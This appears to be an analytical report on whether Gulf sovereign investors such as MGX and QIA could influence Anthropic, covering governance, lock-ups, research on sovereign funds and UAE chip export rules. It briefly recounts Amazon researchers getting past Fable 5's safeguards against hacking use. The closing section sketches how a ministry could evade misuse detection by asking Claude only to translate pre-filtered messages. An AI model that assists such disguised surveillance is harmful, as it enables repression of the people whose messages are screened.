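Anthropic disclosed several of its agreements when it listed. In early October, loops complained that the Trust's founding agreement and the investors' rights agreement were secret, but Rijo lists both among the 33 exhibits the company filed later that month, along with a stockholders' agreement and the founders' agreement. Anthropic blacked out parts of its commercial contracts, including prices and revenue targets.

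A promise to one small shareholder might still not appear there. US securities rules generally require a company to file contracts that are material, meaning important to investors as a whole, and a letter offering quarterly briefings to a fund with 1% or 2% of the stock could easily be too minor to qualify. Investors in private rounds commonly ask for such letters, and for the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage. QIA bought in three rounds in a row, which is consistent with having that right but equally consistent with finding the price attractive.

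The listing made private briefings harder to give. If a listed company tells one shareholder something important, it must normally tell the public too, unless that shareholder has agreed to keep it confidential. A fund that accepted confidential information could not legally trade on it, which is a drawback for an investor that may want to sell. These limits were much weaker before the listing, and for the fourteen months after QIA's first purchase either fund could have received briefings without outsiders knowing.

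## Can an investor without control still influence the company?

An investor without control can still influence a company, which may soften its public positions to please the investor even if the investor never asks. Amodei conceded in the July 2025 memo that Gulf funds could gain "some soft power" in this way. A fund can have this influence only if it has something Anthropic wants and can't easily get elsewhere, or if Anthropic's staff believe it does. By late 2026 other investors could supply nearly everything that MGX and QIA could. Self-censorship by staff is the hardest form of influence to rule out, because it requires no threat and leaves almost no evidence.

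### The hope of more money

Suppose Anthropic is preparing a funding round while its policy staff are writing a paper that criticises surveillance in the UAE. Publishing the paper might cost it an investor:

expected cost = added chance that the fund drops out × cost of replacing its money

Replacing an investor's money usually costs much less than the amount invested, because someone else can buy the shares, perhaps at a slightly lower price. A 1% lower price in Series G would have cost existing shareholders about $280 million. If the paper made that outcome 20 percentage points more likely, its expected cost would be $56 million, which was about a day and a half of Anthropic's revenue in February 2026 and about seven hours' worth by the autumn.

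Offending an investor harms a company far more if nobody else will invest. At the time of the memo, offending a fund could have left Anthropic training a smaller model than OpenAI's. The pressure weakened as other investors competed to buy shares. By June 2026, Fortune (2026) described the competition for existing Anthropic shares as "rabid". Gulf News reported that orders for the November public offering came to nearly seven times the shares on sale.

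To have influence, the fund must also care what Anthropic publishes. MGX had a financial reason to keep buying whatever Anthropic published. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that investing over several rounds had kept its average entry price attractive, Varghese reports. Leaving over a policy paper would have meant giving up a very profitable investment. Abu Dhabi might still accept that loss if it thought Anthropic was endangering its supply of American chips, which its AI plans depend on. Anthropic could infer this without being told, since the UAE's wish for chips is public knowledge.

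### Access to executives

A large investor can often get a meeting with a company's senior executives. MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the Emirati government values this sort of contact. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing came as a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies.

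An investor with access to Anthropic's executives can try to persuade them. An executive who regularly meets Emirati officials will hear in detail why Abu Dhabi's data centres are secure, but is unlikely to hear from the people the UAE has imprisoned for their online posts. These meetings can change Anthropic's policy only if they include the people who decide it, above all Amodei, who publishes the main essays under his own name. The officials also have to tell him something he hasn't already considered. By January 2026 he had publicly set out the main argument for building data centres in such countries, which is that those data centres could help democracies compete with China.

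Meetings like these are not always harmful. The officials might be right about security, and Anthropic could use the meetings to ask for limits on surveillance. But if Anthropic later dropped an objection to a Gulf data centre, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the officials had convinced Amodei or he wanted to stay on good terms with them.

### Contracts tied to an investment

Anthropic's relationship with Amazon shows how much a contract can add to an investor's influence. *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Ties With Up to $25 Billion Investment* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) describes an agreement in which Amazon promised new investment and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. In return, Anthropic gets up to 5 gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude. If Anthropic fell out with Amazon, it could therefore lose much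 of the computing capacity it relies on, which matters far more than losing a shareholder.

A Gulf deal might combine an MGX investment with a lease on a G42 data centre or a contract to supply Claude to Emirati ministries. Sovereign funds have opened their home markets to American companies before and helped them with government contracts.

A contract gives an investor influence only if losing it would hurt the company. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up their systems to let staff use Claude. If 25,000 people at the two companies had subscriptions at $200 a month (both figures are invented), Anthropic would receive $60 million a year from them. It could afford to lose that amount, which is less than 0.1% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

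A Gulf data centre would give an investor more influence, because Anthropic could not quickly move a gigawatt of computing to another country. Amodei's rule against Gulf data centres therefore also protects Anthropic's independence by preventing a Gulf investor from becoming a supplier that the company can't replace.

### Self-censorship by staff

Self-censorship doesn't require a threat. A researcher choosing examples for a paper on AI and repression would know that a fund chaired by an Emirati security chief owns part of the company. Because China is a more important example, leaving out the UAE would make the paper only slightly worse, and it would avoid an awkward conversation with a manager who might not have objected.

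Self-censorship requires much less than the other routes. It can happen even if the fund doesn't care about the paper and Anthropic doesn't need its money, as long as staff believe criticism would be unwelcome and nobody senior corrects them. Amodei may have made this more likely with the memo, in which he told the whole company that the investment mattered and that he expected trouble over it. But he also told staff that the investors would be "dictators" and might gain soft power. Staff who have heard their chief executive say this are less likely to think the subject is forbidden.

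A company can reduce the risk cheaply, for instance by asking an outside group to review its work on authoritarian uses of AI, or by keeping the people who write about repression separate from those who raise money. Without such measures, it has to rely on individual employees to notice what they are leaving out.

### The threat to sell

A shareholder who can't outvote the founders can still sell, and a large sale may push down the share price. A lower price would hurt Anthropic's employees, who own many of the shares, and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

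MGX held at least 206 million shares on 19 November, judging by its reported gain. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Directors, other officers and current and former employees, excluding the founders, were free to sell up to 315 million shares at the same time, about 1.5 times MGX's minimum holding.

MGX could not have sold most of its shares then, because Anthropic's existing investors had agreed to wait. MarketWatch gives the dates on which these agreements, known as lock-ups, start to expire:

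| Date | Shares released (Class A and N) |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | up to 353 million |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | about 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow over the next year. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some Anthropic has yet to issue. If each release is shared out in proportion, and nearly all of MGX's shares are locked up, MGX could sell about 4 million on 15 December and about 40 million in total by the release that follows the annual results. That is less than 5% of the first day's trading. MGX's power to move the price by selling is therefore small at first and grows during 2027.

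The threat also has to be believable. If MGX sold everything, pushing the price down by 5%, and received 2.5% less than the starting price on average, it would lose about $500 million on a $20 billion holding. Anthropic would lose no cash unless it was about to sell shares. To raise $50 billion, it would have to issue about 27 million extra shares, or 0.2% of the company. MGX might do more damage by announcing that it had lost confidence in the founders, but doing so because of Anthropic's views on chips would worry the other AI companies it wants to invest in.

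### What sovereign funds have done elsewhere

Economists have reached conflicting results on whether sovereign funds interfere in the companies they invest in. *Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) examined share prices when funds bought or sold, and looked for later signs that the funds had been active. Slightly more than half of the companies had at least one event that suggested monitoring or influence.

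That result makes it hard to assume that a sovereign fund will simply wait for its profits. But it does not measure how often funds interfere for political reasons, because monitoring includes actions other shareholders would welcome, such as pressing a company to replace a bad manager. Dewenter and colleagues also found that share prices reacted more favourably to larger purchases up to a point, and less favourably beyond it. They explain this as a trade-off. A larger shareholder has more reason to watch the managers and lobby for the company, but is also better placed to enrich itself at other shareholders' expense.

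*Friends or Foes?* (2008), a study of 163 announced investments by the funds, found that the companies' profitability, growth and governance did not change significantly over the next three years compared with similar companies. Share prices rose by 2.1% on average over the two days around an announcement, after adjusting for risk. The finance researcher Nuno Fernandes used a much larger sample, which The Hedge Fund Journal puts at more than 20,000 holdings in 7,000 companies between 2002 and 2007. He found better monitoring, more international expansion and easier access to new capital after large purchases.

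Bortolotti, Fotak and colleagues (2009) found a less favourable result in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment Patterns and Performance*, which studied 802 investments by 33 funds between 1985 and 2009. Share prices rose by an average of 1.25% over three days, but most of the companies later performed worse. Without the 403 purchases of US-listed shares by Norway's fund, the average rise was 2.91%, which implies that investors hardly reacted to the Norwegian purchases.

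Three of the same researchers later compared sovereign funds with private investors and found that share prices rose less when a sovereign fund bought shares. They attributed the difference to political interference. Chief Investment Officer's *When (and Where) Activist Investing Goes Wrong* reports that even passive sovereign funds did worse than private investors and might "help to entrench underperforming management teams". But Norway's fund had no negative effects, and Veljko Fotak, one of the researchers, said people should not treat it like funds from less democratic countries.

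Knill, Lee and Mauck (2012) found that sovereign funds tended to invest in countries that had weaker political relations with their own governments, which suggests that they wanted something besides a financial return. Political relations had less effect on how much they invested. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013) found that funds that politicians helped run were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. The politically run funds also tended to buy into industries where shares were expensive and then fell in value. MGX is also politically run, since its chairman is a national security adviser, but its American AI investments have so far done extremely well.

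Most of the research covers companies that, unlike Anthropic, were already listed, and much of it looks at purchases made before 2010. MGX owns only 1% to 2% of Anthropic, the founders control the general vote, and other investors compete to buy the company's shares. These differences suggest that MGX has less influence than the typical investor in these studies. But profits and board changes are poor measures of the influence that matters here. None of these studies would detect a change in a company that grew quickly and kept all its directors but quietly stopped criticising its investor's government.

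The finding about passive funds may be the most relevant. An investor that asks for nothing and supports the founders is useful to them, particularly if other shareholders might want to limit the founders' power. That alone could make a founder want to keep such an investor happy.

### Anthropic's conduct before and after the money

Anthropic has argued more for chip controls since September 2025, when QIA first invested. It published its most detailed case for tighter controls in May 2026, and Amodei appealed to Congress in June and again in November, after the listing. The company might have argued less if Gulf money had influenced it.

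Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors it had backed political groups and expected to continue. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its advocacy might bring investigations or worse treatment in government contracts. MGX bought more shares anyway, so if it objected to the advocacy, it did not object enough to give up the profit.

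But the campaign is a weak test of investor influence, because it is mainly about China. Abu Dhabi can tolerate a ban on selling chips to Chinese companies and may even benefit if that leaves more American chips for other buyers. Anthropic's position on Gulf data centres is a better test. Amodei's opposition to large ones appeared only in the leaked memo until January 2026, when he published his warning about very large data centres in countries with weak institutions. MGX co-led Series G a few weeks later.

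Amodei therefore said more in public about this danger after QIA's first investment, while MGX was probably already discussing its own. That counts against the idea that he kept quiet because of the money. He also put the advice in a footnote and did not name the UAE or Qatar, as a cautious executive might in the middle of a funding round. But he may also have done both simply because he thought China mattered much more.

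Anthropic's construction plans have also stayed within the limit set in the memo. Ten weeks after QIA's first investment, Anthropic announced a $50 billion data centre programme beginning in Texas and New York, according to AFP's *AI startup Anthropic announces $50 bn data centre investment* (2025). The Intercept reported signs of Claude use at G42 and MGX in 2026, but no Anthropic data centre or government contract in the Gulf, though it could easily have missed a private contract. A data centre in Abu Dhabi would be a clear change, but a sales office or an ordinary contract there would not show that the investment had changed anything, because Amodei favoured selling Claude in the region before Anthropic took the money.

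*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance and influence campaigns. The local news site WDBO reports that it described nine influence operations, with origins that included Russia, Iran, Turkey and the Persian Gulf. According to a headline carried by Al-Monitor's *Middle East confronts AI risks* (2026), Anthropic found Claude in use for missile or influence projects in the UAE, Iran and Yemen. A project in the UAE need not be the work of its government, so the finding does not accuse an investor. Still, Anthropic linked the UAE with misuse of Claude two months before a listing in which MGX bought shares, when an anxious company might have preferred to leave that out.

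### What silence can show

Anthropic's *2028* paper warns about authoritarian governments at length without mentioning the UAE or Qatar. It came out on 14 May 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced a funding round that included MGX and QIA. Critics can reasonably find the timing suspicious, but it is unclear how much the omission proves.

It depends on how likely Anthropic was to leave out the Gulf states in any case. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that Gulf money affects what Anthropic writes. If it does, you expect a paper like *2028* to omit the Gulf 95% of the time. If it doesn't, you still expect the omission 80% of the time, because the paper is about competition with China. The probability that the money has an effect is then:

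(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 23%

The omission raises your estimate from 20% to 23%. If the paper had criticised the UAE by name, the same assumptions would lower it to about 6%, because an influenced company would make that criticism only 5% of the time and an uninfluenced one 20% of the time. The figures are invented, but they show why one pointed criticism would be stronger evidence than one omission. Repeated omissions would be stronger evidence than a single one, especially in papers where the Gulf is an obvious example.

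The September misuse report is weaker evidence about investor influence than a policy paper would be. It comes from a team that investigates abuse of Claude and reports what it finds, and that team may be less exposed to pressure than staff who choose which governments to criticise. The report shows that Anthropic does not suppress every unwelcome fact about the UAE, but its policy staff could still be holding back criticism.

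Any silence from Anthropic about the Gulf could also result from pressure in Washington. The Trump administration promotes American AI in the Gulf and has been in open conflict with Anthropic since early 2026, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. Attacking an Emirati chip deal would mean attacking the president's policy as well as an investor. Anthropic has far more to fear from the US government than from a shareholder with 2%, so pressure from the government would explain any restraint at least as well as the investor's influence would.

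Anthropic's response to a particular export licence would be a better test of investor influence than anything it writes about authoritarianism in general. If the US proposed to let G42 import several hundred thousand chips for a single site in Abu Dhabi, Amodei's January advice would seem to apply directly. Objecting would hurt Anthropic's relations with both its investor and the administration.

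### Amazon and the June 2026 controls

In June 2026 Amazon set off, or helped to set off, the most serious regulatory crisis in Anthropic's history. It had invested at least $13 billion by then, but its shares carry no ordinary votes. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to stop people from using the model's hacking skills. Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

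Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. They then gave it 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. When Anthropic did not, the Commerce Department sent it an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreigner access to the models, even one of its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody that night.

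The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce withdrew them on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much Amazon did to bring about the controls. Axios found that at least five other companies also called officials. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said it acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to cooperate, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an official who also blamed the company's response. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was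 narrow and that people could get similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Amazon had a financial reason not to want them, since they could have scared investors away from Anthropic's listing and reduced the value of its own shares. Amazon also sells cloud services to many customers whom a hacking tool could harm. There is no need to assume it was trying to control Anthropic.

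The episode still shows that an investor's voting rights are a poor measure of its influence. The founders' majority would have protected Anthropic from a hostile vote, but Amazon went to a government that could shut down Anthropic's best products within about a day. Amazon could do this because it had technical knowledge and the attention of senior officials. The calls from other companies suggest that it did not need to own shares.

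A Gulf investor would also need access to Washington and the ability to find a serious flaw in a new model. The UAE already has that access as a security partner and a large buyer of American technology, and would keep it if MGX sold every share. It probably lacks Amazon's ability to find such a flaw, unless Anthropic gives Emirati researchers early access to its models. The Emirati government could complain about Anthropic to the White House on other grounds, such as that the company's campaign was endangering a trade deal. Being a shareholder might make the complaint sound better informed, but the White House would take it seriously mainly because of the diplomatic relationship.

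That day, Anthropic refused to take down the models during hours of calls from officials who could badly damage its business, and gave in only when it received a legal order. A company willing to do that seems unlikely to obey a small shareholder's private request. But a public demand to withdraw a product gives executives something definite to resist, while dropping a paragraph about the UAE from a draft is a much smaller concession that nobody outside the company would know about.

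### How the listing changes the risk

The listing made Anthropic less dependent on any one investor. Before November 2026 it had to negotiate with large funds to raise money, and a fund that refused might have discouraged others. It can now sell shares to thousands of investors at once, and neither MGX nor QIA has to agree to the next sale.

Anthropic can no longer choose its shareholders. In 2024 it could stop a Saudi fund from buying FTX's stake in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia can now buy Anthropic stock on Nasdaq, and the public might not learn of a purchase for months if it stayed below the levels that require prompt disclosure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that non-voting Class N shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A Gulf fund could therefore acquire votes by buying stock from Amazon or Google, though not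 enough to outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

Free trading also makes it easier for dissatisfied investors to sell than to try to change the company. Once the lock-ups expire, a fund that dislikes Anthropic's views on chips can sell its shares gradually, without a quarrel or a public explanation. Private investors who can't sell easily have more reason to press for changes. But Anthropic's executives will now see the share price every day, and may pay more attention to anything that could lower it.

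Private deals will still matter, because Anthropic has about $800 billion of compute commitments to pay for. A Gulf fund that offered to finance much of the next set of data centres would have far more bargaining power than it has as a small shareholder, even if the data centres were in Texas.

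## What do the Gulf states gain, and could it strengthen their own AI?

The UAE has gained the most, because MGX's Anthropic shares have risen in value by about $20 billion. That profit could buy a great many AI chips, but it probably hasn't given the UAE any it would otherwise have lacked, because Abu Dhabi already had plenty of money. A shortage of US export licences limited its chip purchases, and in July 2026 the US removed most of that limit for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic.

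### What a stake brings

MGX's gain equals about 5% of everything Mubadala owned at the end of 2025. It is mostly on paper, because the lock-ups stop MGX from selling most of its shares until 2027.

MGX also owns shares in Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI. Varghese counts five follow-on investments in OpenAI alone. MGX has also invested in Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which has merged with xAI. If MGX put $1 billion into each of three developers, and one quadrupled in value while the other two lost half of theirs, its $3 billion would become $5 billion, no matter which one quadrupled.

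The shares also protect the UAE if its own AI industry disappoints. If Emirati companies fall short of the government's goals because American companies take most of the profits, the UAE will at least own a stake in the American companies.

A large investor also learns about the industry. At their October 2026 meeting, MGX's directors discussed sales growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as SpaceX's rising income from leasing out computing capacity. This information is useful to a government that plans to rent out data centres and needs to know how fast demand is growing, though it would not help an Emirati engineer train a model. Investors' advantage has shrunk since November because anyone can now read Anthropic's accounts.

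The last benefit is better standing with the US government. It is the hardest benefit to value, but it could be worth the most because US officials decide who may buy the chips.

### What the profits could buy

In the July 2025 memo, Amodei treated a claim on future profits as much safer than hardware on Gulf soil. But a fund can sell its shares and spend the proceeds on hardware. A fund that invested $500 million in February 2026, at the $380 billion valuation, would have owned about 0.11% of Anthropic by the November listing, after dilution. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, a figure also given in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). The fund's stake would have been worth $1.7 billion, a profit of $1.2 billion.

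Chip prices are harder to find, but GMT8 Press' *The United States has authorized the export of advanced American semiconductor products* (2025) cites an estimate of $1 billion for 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about $28,600 each. That estimate is a year old and probably low. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives about 27,000 chips for 84 megawatts, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip. On these figures, the $1.2 billion would buy about 42,000 chips, which would need about 130 megawatts.

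The chips can't run without servers, buildings and a power supply. Hancock puts the cost of the campus that G42 is building near Abu Dhabi, which is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, at about $30 billion. That can't cover all 5 gigawatts, because the chips alone would cost about $46 billion. If it covers only the first gigawatt, chips included, each megawatt costs $30 million.

| | Profit on a $500 million stake ($1.2 billion) | MGX's reported gain ($20 billion) |
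|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 42,000 chips, or 130 megawatts | 700,000 chips, or 2,200 megawatts |
| Share of the 5-gigawatt campus | 2.6% | 44% |
| Finished data centre at $30 million a megawatt | 40 megawatts | 670 megawatts |
| Share of the 5-gigawatt campus | 0.8% | 13% |

The profit on a single $500 million stake is trivial compared with the cost of the campus, but MGX's total gain could pay for more than half of the first gigawatt.

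These figures overstate what Anthropic contributed, because the funds would have invested the money elsewhere if Anthropic had refused it. If the $500 million had doubled in another company's shares, the Anthropic stake would have added $700 million to the fund's wealth, not $1.2 billion. Some of MGX's gain may also belong to outside investors in its fund.

### Whether the Gulf is short of money

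Extra money produces extra compute only if money is what is holding a country back:

compute installed = the smallest of: what it can pay for, what it may import, and what it can house and power

A country with $50 billion and permission to import $1 billion worth of chips can import only $1 billion worth, and another $20 billion of profit would not raise that limit.

Abu Dhabi looks very much like that country. Mubadala's assets grew by 17% in 2025, or about $56 billion, nearly three times MGX's gain on Anthropic. MGX's first fund collected $4 billion more than its target, and its outside investors offered more than MGX had asked for. Dina notes that Abu Dhabi turned to outside investors for the first time to raise the fund, which may mean that the emirate did not want to carry the cost of AI alone, but given how much they offered, this is weak evidence that it is short of money.

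### The chip approvals of 2025

US licences were a much tighter limit. Microsoft, which runs data centres in the UAE, got some of the first. In a post about its $15.2 billion of spending there, Microsoft wrote that its early licences had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in the form of much newer GB300s. A GB300 does roughly eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100, so the September approval covered only about 7,500 chips.

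The first large approvals for Gulf companies came on 19 November 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor them.

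The 35,000 chips G42 was allowed to buy need about 109 megawatts, at 3.1 kilowatts each. That is 2% of the planned campus's power and just over half of its first 200 megawatts. The chips would cost an estimated $1 billion, which the profit on one $500 million stake in Anthropic would have covered. G42 could not have used further profits to buy more chips, so in late 2025 Gulf money could do very little to strengthen Gulf AI without a decision in Washington.

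The timing also supports this. President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the campus in May 2025, but Hancock dates the first shipment of Nvidia chips for it to May 2026. G42 waited a year for chips that it could have paid for immediately, although slow construction may explain part of the delay.

### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from licence group D:4, where Qatar remains, to A:5, a group made up mostly of close US allies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Companies in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips unless they are on BIS's list of approved buyers, but the list includes the most important buyers.

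| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

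The rule doesn't cap quantity, so G42 went from a limit of 35,000 chips to no numerical limit in under eight months. A company that asks to join the list should get a decision within 30 days from the commerce secretary, who consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses the restrictions that remain. The chips may go only to approved buyers and users, and the rules against diversion to China still apply. G42 and Core42 will lose their automatic approval in April 2027 unless BIS approves them again or they "become US companies", a phrase BIS does not define. That deadline gives Washington some leverage over G42, but much less than approving each shipment would, and G42 has nine months to stock up on chips.

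MGX's place in the table matters a great deal for Anthropic because the fund that owns its shares can now apply to import chips itself and expect approval. When Amodei wrote the memo, US licensing was a barrier to an Emirati investor spending its profits on the hardware he did not want its government to have. That barrier has nearly gone for MGX, and it does not apply to the Emirati armed forces, which can draw on the state's budget.

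### Why the US loosened the controls

If owning part of Anthropic had helped the UAE win this treatment, the stake would be worth far more to Abu Dhabi than its profits. There is a little evidence that it did help. BIS cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States as one of its reasons for the rule, and names AI first among the industries that have benefited. MGX's Anthropic shares are part of that investment, but at most a few per cent of it.

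Chip approvals in the Gulf do not follow ownership of Anthropic. Saudi Arabia has no known stake in the company, yet in November 2025 its AI firm HUMAIN got approval for 35,000 chips, the same number as the UAE's G42. Qatar has bought Anthropic shares in three rounds, but the July rule does not help it.

They fit military cooperation much better. BIS credits the UAE with "a key role" in the American war on Iran that began in February 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the decision to the UAE's growing part in Washington's Iran strategy. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), a Middle East Institute memo, had described the earlier approvals as part of "Compute Diplomacy", in which the US uses access to chips to strengthen its alliances.

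Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the rule corrupt. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company tied to Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren also says that the royal behind MGX and G42 secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports her criticism but finds no evidence in the rule itself that these dealings influenced it. If money did buy influence over the licences, it more likely did so through an investment linked to the president's family than through shares in Anthropic, which the administration was fighting at the time.

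### The Abu Dhabi campus

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the first gigawatt of the campus as part of the largest such project outside the United States. That gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

By December 2026 the builders had finished two buildings, which will provide the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned campus. They are not yet in regular use. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, the G42 company in charge, is testing the equipment and preparing the next phase. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another of the seven emirates.

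OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi go well beyond the campus. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports agreements in November covering energy, investment and the use of AI in public services. Funds in the region were also discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing of $20 billion to $30 billion. In such an arrangement, the customer, host and investor can each want something from the others. Anthropic would be moving towards a similar arrangement if it dropped its rule against Gulf data centres.

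Now that G42 can import chips freely, electricity and construction are likely to limit how fast it can expand. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) finds that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Chip supply may be another limit, since BIS promised the UAE access only "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout".

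### The Iran war

The war helped the UAE get chips, but it also showed how exposed those chips would be to attack. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, which were still not working normally in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map beside Al Dhafra, an air base that American aircraft use.

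The UAE has responded by redesigning the project, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Six unnamed sources told Reuters that the planners want to replace the single ten-square-mile site with smaller ones across the country. Some would be underground and have their own air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, what it would cost or how long it would take. The two finished buildings suggest that at least the first phase went ahead at the original site.

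Extra profit could start to matter here, because bunkers, air defences and duplicate equipment all raise the price of each megawatt, and a fund with a $20 billion gain can absorb that more easily. The added expense still doesn't leave Abu Dhabi short of money.

The planners also propose to put the most sensitive military computing inside mountains. This suggests that the government expects its own forces to rely on the data centres, which is close to Amodei's worry about hosting them in the region. He feared that those forces might seize a foreign company's machines, but they won't need to if they can buy their own.

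American customers have stayed in the Gulf despite the war. In October 2026 HUMAIN announced the 84-megawatt expansion, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 megawatts of it are for an unnamed US customer. HUMAIN already runs chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD for customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

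### Compute without a local AI industry

The UAE would need more than chips in Abu Dhabi to become a leading AI developer. Much of the campus is meant for American companies, which will run American models on it. To build its own frontier models, the UAE would also need several hundred of the world's best AI researchers, and profits, export licences and shares in Anthropic don't supply them. As far as is publicly known, MGX's shares also give it no access to Anthropic's unpublished technical work.

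Surveillance needs much less computing power. The first 200 megawatts would support about 64,000 chips, and a small fraction of those could run surveillance using a model that anyone can download for free.

MGX can also buy computing capacity abroad without importing chips. It and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX is also planning a campus of up to 3 gigawatts in France with the AI developer Mistral, which will get priority in using it. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers customers from China and other embargoed countries, so it would not stop an Emirati company from renting chips at sites like these. This route depends more on money than on licences, but the machines stay under American or French law, and those governments could cut off a customer they came to distrust.

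### Selling Claude in the Gulf

Anthropic also sells Claude in the Gulf. Amodei favoured such sales in the memo, as long as the company enforced its usage policy.

The policy Anthropic brought in in September 2025 forbids much of what an authoritarian government might want. Customers may not use Claude to track people's movements or communications without their consent, predict who will commit crimes, censor on a government's behalf, run covert propaganda or develop weapons. Anthropic can agree to different terms with selected government customers if it thinks the safeguards are good enough, but no such agreement with a Gulf government is public.

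To enforce these rules, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, scans use of the model for signs of abuse, and closes accounts. The misuse in the UAE that Al-Monitor reported in September 2026 shows that the company catches some forbidden uses there.

A ministry that knows the rules would be harder to catch than a careless user. If it wanted to find critics of the government among a million private messages, asking Claude to list everyone who insults the ruling family would reveal its purpose. But it could pick out suspicious messages with its own software and ask Claude only to translate them from dialect into standard Arabic. A company that handles customer complaints might send the same request. Anthropic would have to notice who the customer was and where the messages came from, and a contractor's account could hide both.

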